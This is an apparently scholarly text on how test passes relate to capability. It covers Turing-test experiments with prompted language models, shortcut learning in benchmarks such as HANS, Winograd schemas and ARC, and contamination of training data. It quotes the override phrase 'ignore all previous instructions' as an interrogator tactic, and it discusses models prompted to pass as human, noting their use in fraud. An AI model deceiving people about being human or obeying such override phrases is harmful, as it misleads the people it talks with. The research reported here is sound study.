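Shieber's calculation shows that storing every reply is physically impossible, but it doesn't rule out smaller programs that produce sensible replies unintelligently. Scott Aaronson discusses this gap in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Some critics of Searle hold that we could explain how a compact program passes the test only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting, but is reluctant to infer from a program's compactness that it has a mind.

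The first of Block's two candidates for a compact but unintelligent machine combines a relatively small store of conversations with tricks such as picking out keywords and turning the judge's remarks back into questions. The machine would not need to be perfect, since real people also get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could shrink the table enough. Shrinking it that far would require handling grammar, meaning, memory and changes of topic, which he regards as serious research in artificial intelligence rather than a way around it. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a nearly exhaustive table plus a few tricks would be enough.

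Block's second candidate calculates what a particular person would say by simulating the particles in their body, their neurons or their psychology. Such a machine might avoid exponential growth, because it solves the same equations repeatedly however long the conversation lasts. Block called it "arguably" unintelligent. Shieber found this view hard to distinguish from Searle's, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim went too far. If a full simulation of a thinking person thinks, it is not an example of a false pass.

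Neither candidate is clearly a compact machine that could hold any conversation without intelligence. For narrower tests, though, even a complete table may be small. Block makes this point in a later argument against the view that experience consists in how sensations depend on movement. He describes a person who can see almost nothing and can move little more than their eyelids. That person would have so few possible patterns of sensation and movement that an ordinary laptop could store them all, and Block thinks it absurd to credit the laptop with the person's experiences.

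Most AI benchmarks are also narrow in this sense. A table of GSM8K's test problems and answers would easily fit on a phone, and Shieber's argument doesn't rule out such a table, because the questions are limited in number and public. A model could also pass by using a few simple rules that happen to work on most of the problems, and trained networks can give the same answers while differing internally. Nobody can build a table of every possible conversation, so such a table doesn't raise a real test's false-pass rate, but stored answers and simple rules can raise it a great deal, depending on how many of the test's questions they cover.

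## The Turing test: what passing it has shown

Block and Shieber discuss an ideal judge who can ask anything and makes full use of that freedom. Researchers have since run the Turing test with ordinary people as judges, and at least three language models have passed it.

### Turing's game and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game. An interrogator reads typed answers from a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", because settling that by the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll.

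The interrogator can raise any topic people can discuss in writing. Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He also expected a good machine to hide its strengths. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gets the sum wrong.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this was a forecast rather than a pass mark. It follows the philosopher Jack Copeland's interpretation, in which a machine passes if interrogators do no better at detecting it than at detecting a man imitating a woman. Other researchers compare the interrogators' accuracy with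 chance, which is 50%.

Turing revised his test in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). He replaced the single interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines. The jury had to judge "quite a number of times", and would sometimes be talking to a real man. The machine had to fool a considerable proportion of the jury, so one lucky conversation would not have been enough.

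### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

A program can seem human for a few minutes using simple rules. Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966, and its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. ELIZA searches the user's sentence for keywords, chooses a pattern for the most important one, and turns the user's words into a reply. If the user types "I am worried about my exam", it can keep the words after "I am", change "my" to "your", and ask "How long have you been worried about your exam?" without having any information about exams or worry. If it finds no keyword, it makes a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier.

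A therapist is a convenient character to imitate, because therapists often answer a question with another question and clients don't expect them to talk about much else. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes a conversation with ELIZA in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA happened to repeat an earlier remark, and the combination gave the user a new idea about the play. Rapaport thinks this reveals more about the user than about ELIZA.

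*Transcendence* (Kaas, 2023) treats such characters as shortcuts. Another early program, PARRY, imitated a person with paranoia, which made strange replies seem in character. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have forgiven its poor English and ignorance. The organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that the chatbot had passed the test, but they had mistaken Turing's 70% forecast for a pass mark.

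In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls asking Goostman whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books it couldn't remember which ones. Pantsar (2025) writes in *Intelligence is not deception* that most AI researchers seem to have silently agreed that the event was unimportant.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The strongest evidence that machines can pass the Turing test comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. They released a preprint in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full paper in May 2026.

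In an earlier experiment, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk to one witness, either a person or a machine. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, and ELIZA 22%. A judge in that version can call every witness human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time and choose which was human, so a judge who chose the machine also had to reject the real person.

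The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes in total. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of 8 messages in 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with only the basic prompt, and included ELIZA to check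 that interrogators could at least recognise a weak machine.

The table gives each machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
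| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, a standard that is easier to meet in a small sample. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games in the Prolific group, which was not significantly below 50%. The same rate over 300 games would have been significantly below 50%. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so its pass does not depend on the lenient standard.

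ELIZA's results also give a rough false-pass rate for a single game, which most benchmarks lack. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games, or 23%. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win 50%, so a single win is only about twice as likely from such a machine as from ELIZA. Many games are much better evidence. If the games are independent, a machine with ELIZA's win rate has about a 6% chance of winning at least half of ten games, and less than one chance in ten million of winning at least half of a hundred. This supports Turing's suggestion that juries should judge many times. But repetition only rules out luck, and ELIZA's win rate doesn't show how often a more sophisticated but equally unintelligent program would win.

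### The effect of the persona prompt

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, which differed only by about a page of instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

What Marcus describes as ELIZA beating ChatGPT is true only of GPT-4o, and the difference of two percentage points is well within chance. Even a tie is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to measure intelligence. Interrogators picked the two as the human about equally often, although GPT-4o can write computer programs and summarise a contract, while ELIZA can only rearrange sentences.

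Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass. Every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and a language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being one. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view of capability, which requires only that the model reliably succeed under some conditions.

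But the basic prompt had already stated GPT-4.5's goal. The model could play a convincing person once somebody had described one, but did much worse at working out for itself what would be convincing. Jones and Bergen accept that this is a limitation. Some of the credit for the 73% therefore belongs to the people who chose the prompt. They had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the best. They then tested their choice on new participants, with hypotheses registered in advance, so that selection doesn't explain away the result, but the 73% applies only to a carefully chosen combination of model and prompt.

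Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, suggest an explanation based on the transformer, the type of network behind these models. Training fixes some of the numbers a transformer uses to process text, but the network calculates others from the prompt, in a quantity proportional to the prompt's length. Instructions can therefore change the processing itself. They don't claim to have tested this explanation. It would apply equally to a bad prompt of the same length, so it doesn't explain why this persona was so effective. The interrogators' questions and reasons are more helpful for that.

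### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Prompting a model to use slang and act shy improves both.

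Verdicts that a witness was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. In 1950, answering hard questions would have been difficult for a machine, but a modern language model has to avoid showing too much knowledge. Getting a sum wrong, as the witness in Turing's example did, would still be a good strategy.

Some interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude for an AI system. They were reasoning sensibly from their experience of polite chatbots, which ELIZA didn't resemble.

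The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which people use to make language models abandon their prompts. Few interrogators used these tactics, and it is unclear whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models learn from so much writing about both. Shieber argued that conversation can expose a table of stored replies, but his argument depends on the judge asking unpredictable questions, and most of these interrogators asked quite predictable ones.

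### Longer games

Five minutes split between two conversations is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. A new group of 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games (89 of 150) and LLaMa won 55.6% (84 of 151). ELIZA won 16.8% (16 of 95).

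Both language models therefore passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. LLaMa and ELIZA each did about ten points worse than in the five-minute Prolific games. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that extra time helps interrogators a little.

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they removed the time limit. In their test, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, in games that lasted a median of about 12 minutes. In the comparison games, where a man imitated a woman, interrogators were right in 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that language models have passed the Turing test are premature.

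But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt required formal language, almost the opposite of the slang that worked for Jones and Bergen. Game length also had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right. Since a persona can double a model's win rate, this failure is weak evidence about what other models can do with better prompts.

### Tricks and humanlikeness

Marcus calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility" and thinks Jones and Bergen set the bar too low. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that details in their paper made its result less convincing. He argues that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours.

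The 15-minute games address part of this objection. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were also no more accurate. But Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, give interrogators practice with feedback, or reward correct answers. They acknowledge that any of these might let interrogators reliably spot the machine.

Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the models passed through "cheap tricks", such as slang, by pointing to the three-party design. The interrogator compares the machine with a real person, so seeming plausibly human isn't enough. To pass, the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it plays against. Jones and Bergen conclude that a model could not pass through superficial tricks alone, although it might fail for superficial reasons.

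This is a convincing reply to the idea that the models are just better versions of ELIZA. ELIZA's evasions rarely convinced interrogators, whereas the language models kept up a coherent conversation on whatever the interrogator raised. The reply is less convincing if interrogators choose between two fluent witnesses by their style. A person who writes carefully may then lose to a machine that uses slang, even though both could answer harder questions. The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage because nobody had told them what kind of character would seem most human. Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

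A perfect imitation of a typical human witness would win about half its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the test doesn't directly measure similarity to real people. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, so a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen interpret the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness in this sense, not a direct test of intelligence. The standard can also change, and the same persona may stop working if people come to expect slang from chatbots.

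The results are much stronger evidence that machines can impersonate people, because the test directly measures whether a machine can persuade strangers in a text conversation that it is a person. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. The models' dependence on a persona prompt offers little protection, since a fraudster could write one too.

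### What a pass is evidence of

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the Turing test is inductive evidence of thinking. Passing makes it more likely that the machine thinks, but later evidence could overturn that conclusion. As Kaas explains, Moor accepted that discovering how a machine works might show that we were wrong to think it intelligent, as it would if we found a table of stored replies. But he denied that we must know how a machine works before we can reasonably call it intelligent. We judge other people by their behaviour without examining their brains, and Moor saw no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

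We have one reason to be more cautious with machines than with people. People who can hold a good conversation tend to have many other abilities, so a few minutes of talk are informative about the rest. Kaas dismisses appeals to shared biology as chauvinistic, since we would probably not deny that an alien who passed could think. Even if we agree about the alien, we can still expect more false passes from programs designed or prompted to seem human.

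Kaas accepts Moor's view that a pass is evidence, but thinks conversation covers only one kind of intelligence. We should want other tests as well before inferring that a machine thinks like a human. Moor thought it misleading to call the Turing test a single test, because an interrogator can use conversation to examine many abilities. Few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did this, although they could have.

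Kaas also describes the Turing test as a case of Goodhart's law. If a bedroom's tidiness is measured by the amount of clothing on the floor, one can get a perfect score by gluing the clothes to the walls and ceiling. Contests based on the Turing test similarly encouraged programmers to win by finding better ways to distract the judges. The best known, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1991 to 2019 and gave a bronze medal to the best program in each contest, but nobody ever won the silver or gold medal for passing the test. Pantsar notes that Turing opposed training machines specifically to pass his test.

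GPT-4.5 is a less straightforward case, because OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model. Jones and Bergen did look for a prompt that would help it pass, but its fluency didn't come from the prompt. However, language models are trained to predict what people write, so one would expect them to do better on a test of humanlike conversation than on many other tests of intelligence. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* (2024), sees the Turing test's approach in AI companies' use of high scores on behavioural tests as evidence of intelligence. He argues that researchers should stop pursuing high scores and investigate the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

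Rapaport is more sympathetic to judging by outputs. He considers the machine's mechanism irrelevant to the verdict in a Turing test, because the judge doesn't see it. But he thinks we should ask whether a model has consistently passed many such tests with many judges, not whether it has passed "the" Turing test, because there are many versions and the outcome depends on the judge. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and take what they read at face value, from incredulous ones, who know what intelligence requires and probe for it.

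In January 2026, Rapaport judged that language models had satisfied ordinary judges but not incredulous ones. He listed 18 things an incredulous judge might look for, including making and carrying out plans, remembering earlier conversations and caring about the truth. He warned that models might already have some of them, and AI agents that carry out long tasks now make and follow plans. An expert who works through such a list is giving the machine a series of separate tests. The machine might fail several of them and still convince an ordinary interrogator, after five minutes of small talk, that it is the human.

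## Right answers reached by shortcuts

A system can also pass a test by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but fails on other cases of the same task. The best-known example is a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed able to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, who spent years teaching him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, handle fractions and tell the time. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no sign of trickery. He even answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

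The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, which he published in 1907. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In some trials, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. He also used large blinkers to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was nearly always right when he could see someone who knew the answer. Otherwise he was right less than one time in ten.

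Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads slightly without realising it, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by making these movements on purpose.

Having strangers question the horse did not show that it could count, because they also knew the answers and gave the same cue. Harder sums would not have helped either. Pfungst's trials worked because a horse that could count would have performed differently in them from one that watched the questioner. Researchers who test animals, young children and machines still rely on this design.

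### How training finds a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Using any pattern that predicts the answers will reduce the errors, whether or not the designers had that pattern in mind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, mention a network that was good at recognising monkeys but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. Guitars appeared with people but not with monkeys in its training pictures.

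Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside from the same collection as its training examples. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it can't expose a shortcut, because the test examples contain the same regularity that the shortcut relies on.

McCoy and colleagues looked for shortcuts in sentence inference, where a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The judge paid the actor" but not "The actor paid the judge". A model could ignore the grammar and answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

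MNLI, the standard collection for this task, has 392,702 training examples. This word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong one in 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. If the test examples have the same mix, a model that gets every exception wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Even the exceptions do little to make a model learn grammar, because a second shortcut based on negatives can get 133 of them right. In those, only the first sentence contains a negative, as in "I don't care" and "I care".

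### One score, a hundred different models

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS to tell the shortcut from the intended rule. It has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that scored 84% on the standard test. All four were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but most of their scores were below 10% where it failed. Guessing would have given 50%.

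HANS was also harder for people. Crowd workers scored 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS, so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra HANS-style examples. BERT now did very well on HANS, but its score on the standard test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so someone looking only at the standard score would hardly have noticed the difference.

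In a follow-up paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that outputs the label. The table shows how the 100 models scored.

| Test items | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test (MNLI) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
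| All HANS word-overlap items where the shortcut fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase after the subject ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A score of about 84% on the standard test was as likely from a model that got every swapped sentence wrong as from one that got two-thirds of them right, so it gave almost no evidence about which kind of model one had (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The difference seems to come from how the models worked. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better runs as using syntax and the worse ones as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words.

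### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalised this finding in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on set-aside data. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting values, then determine which model it produces.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

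β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.5 and D is 4, the rate is 0.25 a day, and it is the same if β is 0.35 and D is 10. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues used, 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 36% in the second.

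D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their scores on the standard ImageNet test had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and the ImageNet scores did not predict which models would do best. The researchers also found similar variation in models for diagnosing eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

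The variation also shows that BERT could fit its training data without the word-overlap shortcut. Other shortcuts are the best available rule for the training data. For example, one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions, and any model trained to do as well as possible on those pictures would use the ink. If word overlap had been the best rule for BERT's training data, all 100 runs would have failed alike on swapped sentences, as they did on passives. Instead, their results on swapped sentences differed widely.

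BERT is tiny by current standards, and these results are outdated as a guide to what language models can do. But the argument applies to models of any size whenever the test items come from the same source as the training data and more than one rule fits them.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The remedy is to add items, often called contrast items, on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with what became a well-known set of them, made up of paired sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque named the pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972.

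The Winograd Schema Challenge guards against shortcuts by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which changes the noun the pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any other clue suggests the same answer for both sentences, so it must be wrong for one of them. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" therefore gets exactly half of the full set right. Levesque, who proposed the challenge, expected that only a machine with common sense could do much better.

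In 2016 the best entry in a Winograd Schema Challenge competition scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems similar to the schemas. By November 2019 a language model with extra training on this kind of problem had reached 90.1% on the usual set of 273 schema sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's organisers, concluded that success on the schemas does not show that a system has common sense. They were judging the systems of that period, and newer models are much better at everyday reasoning.

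This is partly because the pairing doesn't block shortcuts that use the changed word itself. In one schema a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" either "repaired" or "removed". People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word statistics alone give the answer. Another research group found this weakness in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%). Levesque's rules excluded such sentences, but it had proved hard to tell which ones broke the rules.

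In a 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve Winograd schemas without any understanding. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover clues and knowledge leaking in from training data. When they corrected for these, models did significantly worse. One stricter scoring method gives credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, so a rule that ignores the word that differs between them scores zero instead of 50%.

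### Altered school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to arithmetic with their altered GSM8K problems. A model that knows the method should do about equally well on every version. Across 50 versions of the same 100 problems, the best and worst scores of one small model, Gemma2-9B, differed by more than 12 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered models' scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, did only negligibly worse overall than on the original problems.

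Accuracy fell sharply when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the questions. These drops are harder to dismiss as noise, and they persisted even when the prompt contained several worked examples of the same question. However, the models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models lose less, and none of those that Singh and colleagues tested on rewritten stories dropped by more than 6.8 points. If a model solved some of the original problems by a shortcut that always fails on the altered ones, its score would fall by the share of problems it had solved that way. A drop of 7 points therefore means that the model used such shortcuts on at most about 7% of the test, provided the new problems are no easier than the old. A small drop does not rule out heavy use of shortcuts that still work on the altered problems, or of remembered answers that are still correct for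 them.

### Right answers to abstract puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

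In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 such puzzles. They asked three models for the rule as well as the answer, and judged whether each rule was the intended one. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule that took the least common colours, sorted them by the digits used to encode them, and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were given different digits.

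OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These numbers make the comparison with people look more certain than it is. For about another 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the total for people would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures instead of digits. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases they checked.

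When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores instead understated how well they understood the rules. o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid.

In a preliminary experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, and on a harder successor to ARC it fell from 23% to 15%. They conclude that the model had become too used to the digits. A grid of punctuation marks may also be harder to read. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the original ARC puzzles without the digits, so shortcuts based on digits can't explain most of its success.

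In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked for shortcuts without asking models to state the rule. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63.5% of all the grids, so with one test grid per puzzle it would have passed about 63.5% of the puzzles, but it solved all ten grids in little more than a third of that number.

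Some of the failures may be slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. But three examples often fit several rules. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, compared with 58% when it was trained on 24 examples. They also found signs that the models contain abstractions shared between puzzles, so inconsistent answers don't show that a model has learned nothing general.

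### Instructions that go against habit

Contrast items can also count in a model's favour. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. The test described invented languages whose correct output would look very unlike ordinary text, and gave no examples of that output.

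One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story, the second also asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare pairs, and the third asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. A model that only repeats its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in the second and third stories. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs, respectively. Some models also gave the exact correct answer in a translation task designed so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt.

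Llama, which had no extra training in following instructions, did worse. It used the rare pairs about as often when the prompt only listed them as when it asked for them. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as an existence proof that some models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction against the usual patterns of text, and they don't claim that models understand as people do. But the difference between 0.2% and 57% is strong evidence against the particular shortcut the experiment was designed to detect.

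### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

A contrast item can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut and the capability would lead to different answers, and whoever writes the item usually has to think of the shortcut first. Even training on contrast items may replace one shortcut with another. McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of sentence out of BERT's extra training, and BERT then scored 0% on passives where the second sentence did follow from the first. They suggest it had learned that a passive never implies anything.

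The earlier example of a model with a 43% chance of having a capability shows how unknown shortcuts limit what further testing can establish. After the first pass, the odds that the model had the capability were 3:4, and every incapable model that passed had used a shortcut. Suppose four-fifths of those incapable models use a shortcut that the testers know about, and new contrast items expose all of them. The rest use an unknown shortcut that works on the new items as often as the real capability does. A second pass then changes the odds to 3:0.8, or about 79%. Adding more items aimed at the known shortcut should not raise the testers' confidence any further.

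Generating many varied items, as Mondorf and colleagues did, can catch some shortcuts that nobody has identified, because a shortcut that depends on an accidental feature will fail when that feature changes. But one program generates all the test grids for a given puzzle, so a shortcut that relies on something the program never varies would still pass.

### People use shortcuts too

People take shortcuts too, and a common reply is that nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. Beger and colleagues accept that people might also exploit the digits if they saw the puzzles as text, though nobody has tested this.

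This reply shows that using a shortcut doesn't rule out having the capability. People who misread the sentence about Jerry can usually correct themselves on a second look, and the linguists' 97% on HANS shows that people can apply the intended rule to such sentences. A model that uses a shortcut on easy items may likewise have a better method for hard ones. But the original pass is still no stronger as evidence, since a student who passes an exam by a shortcut hasn't shown that they know the subject.

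An unintended rule is a shortcut only if it fails on some cases of the task. Beger and colleagues call the models' unintended rules different from the ones people were meant to find, but not incorrect.

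## Test answers already seen in training

A model can also pass a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Remembering an answer helps the model with only that question.

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a fraction c of the test questions and can solve a fraction p of the rest. Its score is

c + (1 − c)p

A model that can solve 60% of unseen school arithmetic problems scores 72% on a test if it has memorised 30% of the answers, and 90% if it has memorised 75%. On a memorised question, a model without the capability is about as likely to answer correctly as a model with it, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

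### How test questions enter the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where most benchmarks can also be found. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code-sharing site GitHub holds files of benchmark problems with their official solutions. Outsiders can rarely check what data a developer used, but the makers of the Olmo 3 models publish theirs. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that this data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

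Developers try to remove test questions from training data by searching for long strings of matching text, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that posed the same task as a test question in other words, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems they took from the website CodeForces. The standard filters they tried, used together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. Some of this overlap is hard to call a leak. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise in any large collection of code.

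When a benchmark's designers take tasks from open-source software, the solutions may also be public before the benchmark exists, in the projects' code, release notes or discussions. Bean and colleagues therefore expect contamination even when developers act in good faith.

### What a model remembers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but scores jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, as low as those of models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems. The largest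 model had only 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the experiment doesn't show what a more capable model would learn from the same solutions.

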